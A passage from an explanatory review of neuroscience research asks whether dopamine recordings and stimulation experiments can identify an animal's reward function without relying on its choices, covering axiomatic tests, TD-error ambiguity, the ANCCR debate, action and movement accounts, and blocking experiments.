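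To compare differences in reward, Caplin and Dean define a stronger representation, d(z, p) = G(r(e_z) − r(p)), in which the response depends only on the difference between reward and prediction. Another version requires a lottery's predicted reward to be the probability-weighted average of its prizes' rewards. Both need further assumptions, and Hart's data show why it is risky to infer differences in reward directly from differences in dopamine. In the lever task, dopamine fell about as steeply with negative errors as it rose with positive ones. In a separate Pavlovian experiment, in which some cues led to no food, the slope was 0.56 for positive errors and 0.11 for negative ones.

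The basic axioms do not require sensible predictions. A brain that always predicted more from the poor lottery than from the rich one could satisfy them, because the second axiom requires only consistency. The predictions were sensible in both the fMRI experiment and Hart's, where the same prize evoked a smaller response when it came from a lottery with a higher chance of the better prize. This is evidence for a prediction error beyond what the axioms require.

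A more serious problem is that the axioms don't determine the sign of the signal. If d satisfies them, so does −d. For the first axiom, suppose −d(z, p) > −d(z′, p). Then d(z′, p) > d(z, p), so the first axiom for d gives d(z′, p′) > d(z, p′), and therefore −d(z, p′) > −d(z′, p′). The same argument works for the second axiom. The third is an equality, so it still holds when both sides change sign.

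In the worked example, reversing the signs of the prediction errors gives −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 for the four uncertain cases. A brain would have these same errors if the better prize had a reward of −1 and the worse prize a reward of 0. An experiment with two prizes can therefore show that the brain ranks one above the other, but not which one. So recording from inside the brain has not ruled out the anti-rational rat. Hart similarly notes that one pellet could have evoked more dopamine than four without violating the first axiom, provided it did so for both levers.

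Researchers have used the axioms to identify prediction errors for punishment as well as reward. In an fMRI experiment described in Roy (2020), people learned to avoid pain. Activity in the periaqueductal gray, a region of the brainstem that helps control pain, satisfied the axioms for a prediction error about pain. We know this signal concerns something bad because the experimenters delivered pain and people tried to avoid it, not because the activity satisfied the axioms.

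One solution is to add an assumption about what people want. In *An MEG signature corresponding to an axiomatic model of reward prediction error*, Talmi, Fuentemilla and colleagues (2012) measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces while people gambled, and assumed that they preferred winning to losing. Hardly anyone would dispute this about money, but it is still a small assumption about preference, which the axioms were meant to avoid. A similar assumption would be less safe for an unfamiliar animal and an unfamiliar substance, where a choice-free test would be most useful.

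The axioms also don't test what the signal does. A brain area could receive a copy of the prediction error and use it only to widen the pupils, and its activity would still satisfy the axioms. Hart acknowledges that the experiment did not address causation, and proposes silencing dopamine neurons during the delivery of food to see whether the animal gradually stops responding, as it would if the food had stopped. Such an experiment could also determine the signal's sign, if we define reward by its effect on learning.

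Finally, the numbers that the axioms recover may describe value instead of reward. When the outcome appeared in the fMRI experiment, people learned that they would be paid $5 more later, so their brains may have been comparing a new prediction with an old one. Caplin asks whether the recovered numbers are "rewards" in the usual sense, and whether they would match people's behaviour or events that are obviously rewarding. Answering these questions requires a model that represents reward and value separately, as the temporal-difference equation does.

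### Working backwards from errors to rewards

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists learning the brain's reward functions as one way neuroscience might help make AI safer. It suggests combining several methods, including inverse reinforcement learning. Recordings of prediction errors seem like a natural source of data, because reward is one of the terms in each error. With enough recordings, could we work backwards to the rewards?

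Let us assume much better data than anyone has: a perfect record of the TD error δ at every moment of an animal's life, with its sign, its units and the discount factor γ all known. The error is δ = r + γV(next) − V(now). Now let Φ be any function that gives a number to each state, and imagine a second brain with different rewards and different values:

r′ = r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)

V′ = V − Φ

The second brain's error is

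δ′ = r′ + γV′(next) − V′(now)

= [r + γΦ(next) − Φ(now)] + γ[V(next) − Φ(next)] − [V(now) − Φ(now)]

= r + γV(next) − V(now) = δ

Every term in Φ cancels, so the two brains have the same prediction error. Learners update their values in proportion to this error, so the values of both brains change by the same amount at each step. The difference between their values therefore stays equal to Φ, and their errors never diverge. This is the ambiguity from the previous section with the sign of Φ reversed, and it means that two reward functions can produce the same prediction errors as well as the same behaviour. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied such changes to the reward as a way to speed up learning without altering which behaviour is best. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that these changes have the same effect on a learner as changing its starting values.

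The light and juice from the first section provide an example. The first brain gets its reward from the juice. For the second, Φ is 1 while the light is on and 0 otherwise. With γ equal to 1, the second brain gets a reward of 1 when the light comes on and 0 when juice follows it. It gets −1 if the light goes off and no juice comes. The learning rate is 0.5, as before.

| Trial | Value of the light, first brain | Value of the light, second brain | Error at the light, both | Error at juice time, both |
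|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, juice | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, juice | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, juice | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4, juice withheld | 0.875 | −0.125 | 0.875 | −0.875 |

For instance, on the second trial the first brain's error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0.5, and the second brain's is 0 + 0 − (−0.5). Both equal 0.5, although only the first brain found the juice rewarding.

In the previous section, stopping the juice was enough to distinguish a rat rewarded by juice from one rewarded only by the light. That experiment would not work here, because the second brain loses the 1 it got from the light whenever the juice fails to arrive. It too would learn that the light is no longer worth working for.

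We can still learn the total reward of some sequences from the recordings. In this example, the light and juice together are worth 1 to both brains, and the light without juice is worth 0 to both. In general, when γ is 1, Φ cannot change the total reward of any sequence that starts and ends in the same state. But it can change which event in the sequence provides the reward, which is what someone looking for the brain's reward function most wants to know.

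Researchers could narrow the possibilities by measuring V separately, in the same units as δ, and solving the equation for r. But they would need to know which neurons encode V. If they identified those neurons by comparing neural activity with choices, the method would again rely on choices, which the recordings were supposed to avoid.

Another way is to test naive animals. If an animal that has never seen the light or tasted the juice predicts nothing from either, all its values start at zero, and its first prediction error at the juice equals the reward. The second brain in the table matches the first only because it starts with a value of −1 for the light. An animal is unlikely to be born with exactly this prediction about an arbitrary light. But it could well be born with predictions about a sweet taste or the smell of a predator, and then its first response would mix reward with innate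 value. Laboratory animals are also seldom completely naive, since a new light may resemble one they have seen before.

A third option is to assume that the reward for an outcome does not depend on what came before it. The second brain violates this assumption, because its reward is 0 for juice after the light and 1 for unexpected juice. If an experimenter delivers each outcome after many different events, then under this assumption Φ must be the same number c in every state that can lead to the same outcome. With enough overlap between these sets of states, Φ must be c everywhere. The only remaining ambiguity is a constant, (γ − 1)c, added to every reward, which is zero when γ is 1. The assumption is least plausible for food and water, because a drink is probably worth less to an animal that has just had several. The experimenter would therefore also have to keep thirst constant or include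 it in the description of the state.

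## Recordings: what dopamine neurons report

The calculation above assumed a perfect record of a signal known to be a TD error. Real recordings are much noisier, and researchers disagree about whether dopamine neurons produce a TD error at all. According to rival theories, a burst of dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth finding, an action the animal was unlikely to take, or the animal's push against the floor. If one of these theories is right, we might learn little about reward even from a perfect recording of dopamine.

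### The recordings behind the theory

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, drew on recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Most of the neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a small piece of apple or got a little fruit juice in its mouth, and the bursts were similar for both. A puff of air on the hand or a drop of salty water in the mouth did not produce them.

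In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on. Over several days of training, the burst in most of the neurons moved from the juice to the light, like the error in the first section's worked example. If the juice then didn't arrive, firing dropped well below its usual rate when the juice was due. The drop came more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to signal the time, so something in the brain must have been keeping time.

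Schultz and colleagues showed that a TD learner produces the same pattern. Their model represents the light as a series of signals, each active at a different time step after the light comes on and each with its own adjustable weight. This lets the model predict juice at a particular moment. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over time, and much of the later dispute has been about this part of the model.

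The model also takes a measure of reward, r, as an input. In the simulations, the modellers set r to be positive when the juice arrives. They describe reward as the positive value a creature gives to something, and recognise it by behaviour such as approaching, consuming and learning to repeat an action. The recordings are good evidence that dopamine neurons respond to juice as a TD error would if juice were the reward, but they are not separate evidence that juice is the reward. A brain born with a prediction about sweet tastes could show the same burst at the first drop.

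### Equal surprises, unequal bursts

In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) tested whether the bursts follow how much the juice is worth to the monkey rather than its volume. If r depended only on volume, two surprises of the same volume should produce the same burst.

The researchers first measured each monkey's utility for reward amounts between 0.1 and 1.2 ml, setting the utility of the smallest amount at 0 and the largest at 1. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and a gamble with equal chances of 0.1 and 1.2 ml, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. The certain amount that the monkey valued the same as an equal-chance gamble between 0.1 and 0.76 ml then had a utility of 0.25, and further gambles filled in the rest of the utility curve. The curve was shallow for small amounts, steep in the middle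 and shallow again for large amounts. It also predicted the monkeys' choices in 12 new gambles.

Next, the team recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys made no choices. A monkey saw a cue for one of three gambles and then received one of two equally likely amounts. The larger amount was always 0.15 ml more than the average for that gamble.

| Possible amounts | Average | Surprise when the larger amount came | Size of the dopamine response (effect size) |
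|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 ml | 0.25 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 ml | 0.65 ml | 0.15 ml | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 ml | 1.05 ml | 0.15 ml | 0.6 |

The response was about twice as large in the middle, where the utility curve was steepest. When the smaller amount came, the drop in firing was not significantly related to the curve across the population. Dopamine neurons fire slowly even at rest, so their firing has little room to fall.

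The recordings meet the weakest standard of independence, since the monkeys were not choosing at the time. But the researchers interpreted them using a utility curve derived from choices. In a separate test, they gave the monkeys unexpected drops of juice of different sizes. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) shows that the responses of 17 neurons rose with drop size in much the same shape as the utility curve. When Stauffer and colleagues used the neural responses to train a learning model, it learned to predict the expected utilities they had worked out from choices. So in principle an experimenter could draw the curve from the neural responses first and use choices only to check it.

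The axiomatic tests, however, left open how steeply a neuron's response rises with the error. A curved response to juice might therefore come from a curved reward function, or from neurons whose response is curved even though the reward function is straight. Without the match with choices, we would have no reason to prefer the first explanation.

### A theory that looks backwards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, argue that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens does not carry a TD error. A TD learner predicts how much reward will follow a cue. In their theory, the animal instead looks back from an important event, such as getting sugar water, and works out which cues came before it more often than chance would explain. They propose that dopamine marks the events whose causes the animal should look for, and they call this signal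 the adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR).

The theory assumes that each cue leaves a memory trace that fades with time. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales*, a later paper on the same model, gives the central calculation, which in simpler notation is

C = M(at reward) − M(at all times)

M(at reward) is the average strength of the cue's trace when the reinforcer arrives, and M(at all times) is its average strength overall. If C is positive, the cue tends to come shortly before the reinforcer.

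Suppose each tone adds 1 to the trace, which then decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 seconds. Tones come at random, once every 40 seconds on average, and juice follows each tone after 3 seconds. Over time, the trace averages 10/40, or 0.25. When juice arrives, the tone 3 seconds earlier contributes about 0.74 and other tones contribute 0.25 on average, so C is 0.99 − 0.25 = 0.74.

Suppose the experimenter also adds an equal number of drops of juice at random times. The trace averages 0.25 at these extra drops, so its average over all drops falls to 0.62 and C falls to 0.37, although juice still follows every tone.

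To predict what comes after a cue, the animal has to turn this backward association into a forward one. The two can be very different. If a tone comes before every drop of juice, but juice follows only one tone in ten, the backward probability is 100% and the forward probability is 10%. The model converts one into the other with Bayes' rule:

P(juice after tone) = P(tone before juice) × P(juice) / P(tone)

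It then takes a weighted sum of the backward and forward contingencies and subtracts what other cues already explain. In simulations, the result is high for juice before learning and for the cue after learning, and negative when juice fails to arrive. The 1997 recordings therefore fit both theories.

Jeong and colleagues ran eleven tests for which the theories make different predictions. In the simplest, eight mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response to the drops grew in all eight mice, as ANCCR predicts. Under that theory, the response should start low, because the mouse has no memory of earlier drops, and then grow. Under the TD theory, the first drops should produce the largest response, because nothing predicts them, and the response should then shrink slightly as the mouse learns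 that sugar water is common in this place.

The same recordings provided a second test. A drop that comes soon after the previous one is earlier than expected, so it should produce a larger TD error than a drop that comes after a long wait. The mice's dopamine responses were instead larger after longer waits, as ANCCR predicts.

In another experiment, sugar water always came about three seconds after a short tone, but the tones came at random times. Sometimes a second tone sounded while a mouse was still waiting for the sugar water from the first. A standard TD model treats the second tone as the start of a new trial, which implies that the sugar water will now come later, so the model's prediction error is negative. The dopamine response to the second tone was smaller than to the first, but still positive.

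The first of these results is less decisive than it looks, because an unpredicted drop should produce a constant or shrinking error only if its reward stays the same. If the reward rose as the mice became familiar with sugar water, the error could rise too. Jeong and colleagues point out that the mice licked at high rates from the first drop, so sugar water was already valuable to them, but this does not show that the reward from each drop stayed the same over several hundred drops. It is harder to explain the effect of the wait between drops this way.

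The tests also depend on how the TD model divides time into states. Jeong and colleagues used conventional assumptions about states and acknowledge that they could not rule out every alternative. They argue that this flexibility is a fault because it currently makes the TD theory impossible to disprove.

### The replies to ANCCR

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, designed an experiment in which ANCCR should fail. Thirsty mice learned that one smell, odour A, led to water 75% of the time. The team then doubled the amount of water per session, giving one group the extra water without warning and the other group the same extra water after a new smell, odour C.

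The dopamine response to odour A fell sharply in the eight mice that got unannounced water, and much less in the five that got announced water. Anticipatory licking fell in the first group and stayed about the same in the second. The published ANCCR model predicts that the dopamine response should fall by about the same amount in both groups, because odour A came before only half of the water in each, making its backward association equally weak. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of settings for the model, and none produced the observed pattern.

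A TD model can explain this. The error at odour A is the value of odour A, with a small discount for delay, minus the value of the moment before. If water can arrive without warning, the moment before has a fairly high value, so odour A adds less. If a smell comes before every delivery of water, water is always at least a few seconds away during the wait between trials. Discounting keeps the value of that wait lower, so odour A still produces a large error.

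But only some TD models make this prediction. One that had no states for the time between trials predicted no change in either group. Another, which tracked time perfectly throughout the wait, predicted a similar fall in both. The model that worked best assumes that a mouse is unsure whether it is early in the wait or the next trial could start at any moment, and that its belief gradually shifts towards the second. Qian and colleagues built these states by hand for this task, the sort of freedom that Jeong and colleagues had criticized. Qian's team therefore also trained artificial neural networks that received only the smells and the water and learned from TD errors. The networks reproduced the results and developed internal states similar to the hand-built ones.

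A commentary in the same issue, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), describes the findings as reaffirming the TD theory. In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to changes in specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2024) had weakened the link between a cue and one particular reinforcer, and their results had seemed to favour ANCCR. Qian and colleagues applied their TD models to this experiment and found that they could also explain its results.

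The dispute has continued. In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) taught mice that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. One group then heard tone A without sugar water until they stopped licking to it. When tone A led to sugar water again, they resumed licking within a few trials, so they had kept the memory. A second group also heard tone A without sugar water, but between presentations of tone B, which still led to sugar water. When tone A led to sugar water again, 40% of this group never relearned to lick to it, and the rest relearned as slowly as they had first learned.

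ANCCR predicts this because the backward association changes only when sugar water arrives. In the second group, each drop not preceded by tone A weakened the memory. The first group got no drops, so their memory stayed intact. In other theories, animals keep the old memory by assigning the new experience to a separate context. To test this, the team gave a third group five days of tone A alone, then several days of tone B with sugar water. Under those theories, the old memory should have been protected after the first five days, but these mice also relearned tone A more slowly than tone B. A neural network like the one Qian and colleagues used did not reproduce the difference between the first two groups.

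The 2026 experiments also suggest how ANCCR might account for Qian and colleagues' result. Mice took longer to stop licking in response to tone A if tone B still brought sugar water, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to mice generalising from one cue to the other. Generalisation from odour C might likewise have supported the response to odour A. ANCCR would then need an extra assumption about which cues mice treat as similar, just as the TD theory needs assumptions about states.

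Other evidence also supports a backward-looking model. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each pairing of a cue and a reinforcer when the pairings are further apart. The increase is proportional to the spacing, so over a fixed period mice learn about as much from a few pairings as from many. A backward-looking model explains this, whereas in a standard model every extra pairing adds to learning.

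The evidence does not yet settle which theory is right. Qian and colleagues' result is strong evidence against ANCCR as first published, but the slow relearning in the third group is hard to explain without something like backward learning. Neither theory explains how to identify reward, because each relies on the experimenter to supply it. The TD model takes r as an input. ANCCR assumes that some events are "innately meaningful", and its prediction for an unexpected drop of sugar water settles at roughly the drop's "incentive value", which the experimenter also has to supply. ANCCR counts punishments among the meaningful events too, so if it is correct, a burst of dopamine might show that something matters to the animal without showing that it is good.

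### Errors about actions

The dispute so far has been about dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, but dopamine seems to carry a different signal in the tail of the striatum, at the back of the structure. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to listen to a cluster of tones and go left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. In the lower striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, dopamine rose when a mouse got its reinforcer and dipped when it did not. In the tail, dopamine responded little to the outcome but rose when the mouse turned to the side opposite the sensor in its brain.

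The team proposes that this signal is an action prediction error, which is the difference between the action taken and how strongly the brain predicted it. Suppose a mouse at first goes left on half the trials when it hears low tones. The error when it goes left is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once it goes left on 90% of those trials, the error falls to 0.1. The calculation doesn't include how good the outcome is.

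Several results support this account over a simple response to movement:

- The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning angle explained little of the decline.
- It was smaller when a mouse had made the same move in response to the same sound on the previous such trial.
- It grew when the experimenters replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the mice made a familiar move in an unfamiliar situation. White noise had no significant effect on dopamine there when mice heard it while exploring an open arena.
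- It did not change significantly when the reinforcer was larger or smaller than usual.

The signal also affects learning. When Greenstreet and colleagues paired extra dopamine release in the tail of the striatum with an action, the mice became more likely to take that action when they heard the same sound. Pairing the action with release in the lower striatum had no such effect in this test.

This is a problem for the earlier idea that we could identify reward by its effect on learning. Dopamine in the tail strengthens what the animal has just done, as a reward signal should, but it does so whether or not the action led to anything good. If strengthening recent actions were enough to make something a reward, an unexpected left turn would be a reward. A definition based on learning therefore needs a further condition on the kind of learning, for example that the signal must depend on outcomes.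 The axiomatic tests would help here, because with two possible actions an error of this form is the same as surprise, which fails the first axiom.

### Errors about neutral events

Dopamine also responds to events that seem to have no value. Schultz and colleagues (1997) noted that dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli, usually for only a few presentations. Kutlu and colleagues (2022) found that new, neutral stimuli raise dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice, and that the response fades as the mice get used to them. Using light to change this response altered how well the mice later learned about the stimuli, so the response itself affects learning.

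We could try to fit novelty into the TD theory by saying that new things are rewarding, perhaps because an animal that explores will find more food. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that is harder to explain this way. The researchers played rats pairs of neutral cues, with cue A always before cue B and cue C always before cue D. The rats got no food during this stage and did not have to do anything.

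At first, all four cues produced similar peaks of dopamine. The peaks then shrank with repetition, as expected if they reflected novelty. But in the 14 rats, the responses to B and D shrank faster and further than those to A and C. The rats had heard all four cues equally often, so the difference must have arisen because A predicted B and C predicted D.

Two more experiments supported this explanation. In five other rats, the team reversed the order, so that B came before A and D before C. The responses to B and D recovered immediately, although neither cue was new. In six more rats, the team swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. The rats still heard a cue before each one, but not the cue they had learned to associate with it, and the dopamine response returned.

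The results do not show the whole TD pattern, in which the response to the first cue, A, grows. The response to cue A shrank, though more slowly than the response to cue B. Fading novelty may have hidden some growth, but the recordings cannot show whether it did. Costa and colleagues also do not require such prediction errors to be both positive and negative, or to mark anything as good or bad.

One could still save the original theory by assuming that any unpredicted sound is slightly rewarding. The reward function would then include whatever the brain fails to predict, and the claim that dopamine signals reward prediction errors would mean little more than that it signals prediction errors.

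In the last part of the experiment, the rats learned that cue B led to food, then heard cue A again. They looked for food more during cue A than during cue C, although neither had ever been followed by food. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected this inferred value. When the team had switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex, dopamine reflected the value less clearly and the rats did not favour cue A. The same fibre in the same rats therefore recorded errors about neutral sounds on one day and differences in value on another. An experimenter with only the dopamine recordings would have had difficulty distinguishing the two.

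### Bad outcomes

If dopamine carried the whole reward scale, it should also distinguish between bad outcomes. Goedhoop, van den Boom and colleagues tested this with loud white noise in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine tracks aversive stimulus duration and prediction but not value or prediction error* (2022). They first showed from behaviour that rats dislike the noise. When it played in one quarter of an open box, rats spent only about 10% of their time there. Rats also chose between two levers that both gave a food pellet, but only one of which set off noise. They avoided that lever more when the noise was 96 decibels than when it was 70.

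Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens fell steadily while the noise lasted and recovered when it stopped. But it fell by about the same amount at 70, 80, 90 and 96 decibels, even though the rats' choices showed that they could tell these noises apart and cared about the difference. Stauffer and colleagues found something similar in monkeys. When the monkeys got less juice than expected, the dips in firing did not clearly follow the utility curve.

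Other studies of the same region have found that unpleasant events raise dopamine, as Goedhoop and colleagues acknowledge. Whether dopamine rises or falls is therefore not a reliable sign of whether something is good or bad. At best, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens seems to give a detailed ranking of good outcomes and a crude one of bad outcomes.

### Is it just movement?

Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) offer a more radical alternative in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*. In many of these experiments, a clamp holds the mouse's head still and the experimenters record little behaviour apart from licking, but the mouse can still push against the clamp. Using force sensors, the team found that some dopamine neurons in the VTA were active when mice pushed forwards and others when they pushed backwards. These neurons were also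 active during spontaneous movements, whether or not the mouse had learned anything or could predict what was coming.

The team reports that differences in force and licking fully account for the patterns that other researchers attribute to prediction errors, including the effects of reinforcer size and probability and the dip in activity when the reinforcer fails to arrive. In their view, the neurons adjust how quickly and strongly the animal acts.

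This is plausible because a mouse that expects a large drop of water may well lean towards the spout harder than one that expects a small drop. Value and force then rise together, and an experimenter who measures only one of them could attribute the other's effect to it. Even the classic recordings could have this problem. In the well-known 1997 example of a neuron that paused when juice failed to arrive, the monkey got no juice because it had made a mistake, so its movements as well as its predictions may have been different on those trials.

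Some of the evidence already described is difficult to explain by movement:

- During the pairing of neutral cues, Costa and colleagues' rats rarely went to the food port and did so about equally often for every cue, but dopamine still distinguished predicted cues from unpredicted ones.
- White noise made Goedhoop and colleagues' rats run faster while their dopamine fell. From trial to trial, running speed explained less than 0.2% of the variation in dopamine during the noise.
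- Grove and colleagues found dopamine neurons that became active many minutes after water entered the stomach, without any gross change in movement.

However, none of these studies measured small forces as Bakhurin and colleagues did, so subtle movements could still have had an effect. The best test would be to repeat experiments such as Costa and colleagues', this time with force sensors.

A close match between dopamine and force would also not show that dopamine is only about movement. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that short bursts of dopamine both teach an animal its responses and help produce them. If a prediction error makes the mouse push harder, force will follow the error, and a statistical model based on force will predict dopamine well even though dopamine carries the error. Recordings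 alone cannot easily separate these possibilities. Bakhurin and colleagues also report that switching the neurons on and off changed how hard the mice pushed without affecting what they learned, which conflicts with the results of many earlier interventions.

If the movement account is correct, dopamine recordings would not let researchers identify a reward signal without relying on behaviour. The recordings would indirectly measure how vigorously an animal moves towards or away from something, which a force sensor could measure without surgery.

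### Does a broader theory still pick out reward?

Defenders of the prediction-error theory of dopamine accept that the original version was too simple. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, consider three challenges to it: dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches its goal, it responds to sensations and movements, and it influences which action the animal takes. They argue that a modified and generalised prediction error can explain all three, but accept that some other findings seem to need a fundamentally different explanation.

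One way to generalise the theory is to replace reward in the TD equation with some other quantity x:

δ = x + γP(next) − P(now)

Here P is the total future amount of x that the brain predicts. If x is the reward from juice, this is the ordinary TD error. If x is 1 when cue B sounds and 0 otherwise, it is a prediction error about cue B, like the ones Costa and colleagues propose. The action prediction error has a similar form but includes no prediction beyond the present action.

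A more modest change keeps reward but divides it up. Takahashi, Stalnaker and colleagues (2023), in *Dopaminergic prediction errors in the ventral tegmental area reflect a multithreaded predictive model*, propose that the brain runs several predictions in parallel instead of a single chain of time steps. For example, a rat might keep separate predictions for two flavours of milk. Costa and colleagues point out that such theories are still about events that matter to the animal, so they do not predict errors about neutral cues.

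The full generalisation explains more of the recordings, but it weakens the connection with reward. Under the original theory, an experimenter who found a prediction error in dopamine could conclude that whatever caused it was a reward or a change in predicted reward. Under the broader theory, the same pattern shows only that the brain is predicting something, which might be juice, a sound or a turn to the left.

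We then need another way to tell which errors are about reward. We could look for errors that explain the animal's choices, as Stauffer and colleagues did, but that method relies on choices again. We could look for errors that strengthen the actions before them, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum does this regardless of the outcome. A signal's location also helps, since dopamine in the lower striatum follows outcomes more closely than dopamine in the tail. But researchers learned this by giving animals water, juice and food, which the researchers already assumed were rewarding.

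They had good reasons for doing so, since thirsty animals drink and hungry ones eat. Even in their first experiment, in which untrained mice made no choices, Jeong and colleagues assumed that sugar is innately rewarding to mice, and they supported this by citing a study of which drinks mice prefer.

Without assuming in advance which stimuli are rewarding, an experimenter could give untrained animals many different unexpected stimuli and record dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. At first, sugar water and an unfamiliar sound would both raise dopamine. With repetition, the two responses should diverge. The response to neutral sounds shrank in Costa and colleagues' rats, whereas the response to sugar water grew in Jeong and colleagues' mice and stayed high. Loud noise should lower dopamine, and this effect should not fade. The experimenter could therefore sort the stimuli into groups without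 offering the animals a choice.

This would be real progress, but the recordings alone wouldn't show which group was good and which was bad. Researchers interpret a lasting rise as good and a lasting fall as bad because the rise came with juice, which monkeys reach for, and the fall came with noise, which rats avoid. To find out what the rise does in the brain, researchers have to produce it themselves.

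## Interventions: creating and blocking the signal

In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner let rats send electric current into their own brains. According to *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, the current acted as a reinforcer in several regions, and later researchers disrupted this effect by blocking dopamine with drugs or damaging the dopamine system.

Interventions can also show whether a burst of dopamine is good or bad, which the recordings didn't show. According to *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity*, animals learn to press levers that stimulate their dopamine neurons and to prefer places where they received this stimulation. They also learn to avoid places where experimenters inhibited the same neurons. If we define reward by its effect on learning, a burst of dopamine in these experiments is positive.

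But self-stimulation does not show which quantity the experimenter has changed. Suppose a rat presses a lever for the first time, all its values are 0 and γ is 1. The current might add 1 to the reward, the value of the next state, or the TD error itself. In each case the TD error is 1, and the rat becomes more likely to press again.

With electrodes, it is also unclear which neurons the current excites. In *Does phasic dopamine signalling play a causal role in reinforcement learning?*, Shizgal, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues discuss the most thoroughly studied site, a bundle of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. Dopamine fibres there are thin and hard to excite with current, so an electrode probably acts mainly on other fibres. The effect of the stimulation also adds to that of sugar solution in the rat's mouth and competes with it, which suggests that the current imitates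 the value of a natural reinforcer. Optogenetics lets experimenters stimulate dopamine neurons alone, but they must still find out whether the activity works as a reward or as an error.

### A test that separates reward from error

Psychologists had a suitable test long before optogenetics, based on an effect called blocking. A rat first learns that a tone predicts food. The experimenter then adds a light to the tone, and the same food follows. When the light later comes on alone, the rat hardly responds, although food has followed the light many times.

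Prediction errors can explain blocking. Suppose the food has a reward of 1 and the rat adds up the predictions from cues that occur together. After the first stage, the tone has a value of 1. When the light is added, the error when the food arrives is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the rat learns nothing about the light. Dopamine neurons behave as this account predicts. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that they do not respond when nothing follows a blocked cue, but fire a burst if a reinforcer arrives, because the cue did not predict one.

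Now suppose the experimenter stimulates dopamine neurons as the food arrives. The stimulation might add 1 to the reward, or it might fix the error at 1 whatever the rat predicts. The table shows the error on the first trial with both cues.

| Stimulation | If it adds 1 to the reward | If it fixes the error at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 1 = 0, so no learning about the light | 1 − 1 = 0, so no learning about the light |
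| Second stage only | 2 − 1 = 1, so the rat learns about the light | 1, so the rat learns about the light |
| Both stages | 2 − 2 = 0, so no learning about the light | 1, so the rat learns about the light |

Only the last row distinguishes the two accounts. If stimulation is a reward, the rat comes to expect it along with the food, and the tone's value rises to 2. If stimulation instead holds the error at a set value, no amount of expectation can cancel that error.

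The test would not distinguish the two accounts if stimulation simply added 1 to the error that the brain had already computed, because (r − V) + 1 equals (r + 1) − V. The accounts differ only if the brain cannot fully cancel the extra burst. This is plausible because light acts directly on the dopamine neurons, after the brain has combined reward and prediction, and because these neurons can reduce their firing only slightly.

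Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) carried out the experiment in the second row in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*. When they stimulated dopamine neurons at the time of an expected reinforcer, rats learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Stimulation also slowed the decline in rats' responses to a cue that sugar no longer followed. This was important evidence that bursts of dopamine cause learning, but the stimulation would have had these effects whether it acted as a reward or as a prediction error.

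Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, tested the last row. They first reproduced the earlier result in 15 rats. Then they trained 36 rats in four groups. In the main group, they stimulated dopamine neurons during food delivery in both stages. They measured how long the rats kept their heads in the food port during the added cue, and compared this with the time during a control cue that had come before unexpected food.

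In the main group, the two times differed by only 0.4 percentage points, so blocking had failed. In the other groups, rats spent at least 10 percentage points less time in the port during the added cue. One of these groups lacked the light-sensitive protein, and another received its stimulation between trials. In the last group, stimulation accompanied the food after the control cue, but the rats did not respond to that cue any more than other rats. This suggests that stimulation had not made the food more valuable.

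These results favour interpreting the signal as an error rather than a reward. But with so few rats per group, the experiment could have missed a partial blocking effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the main group ran from about −9 to +8 percentage points. Because Usypchuk and colleagues stimulated the dopamine neurons all together, they also allow that some might signal reward while others signal errors. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, comment on a study that also concluded that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error and not simply by changing the perceived value of the reinforcer.

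The rats in these blocking experiments never had to choose between options, in training or in the test. The method therefore meets the second standard of independence, in which choice plays no part in defining the signal. It still relies on behaviour, because researchers infer learning from a hungry rat putting its head in a food port.

### Removing the burst at a cue

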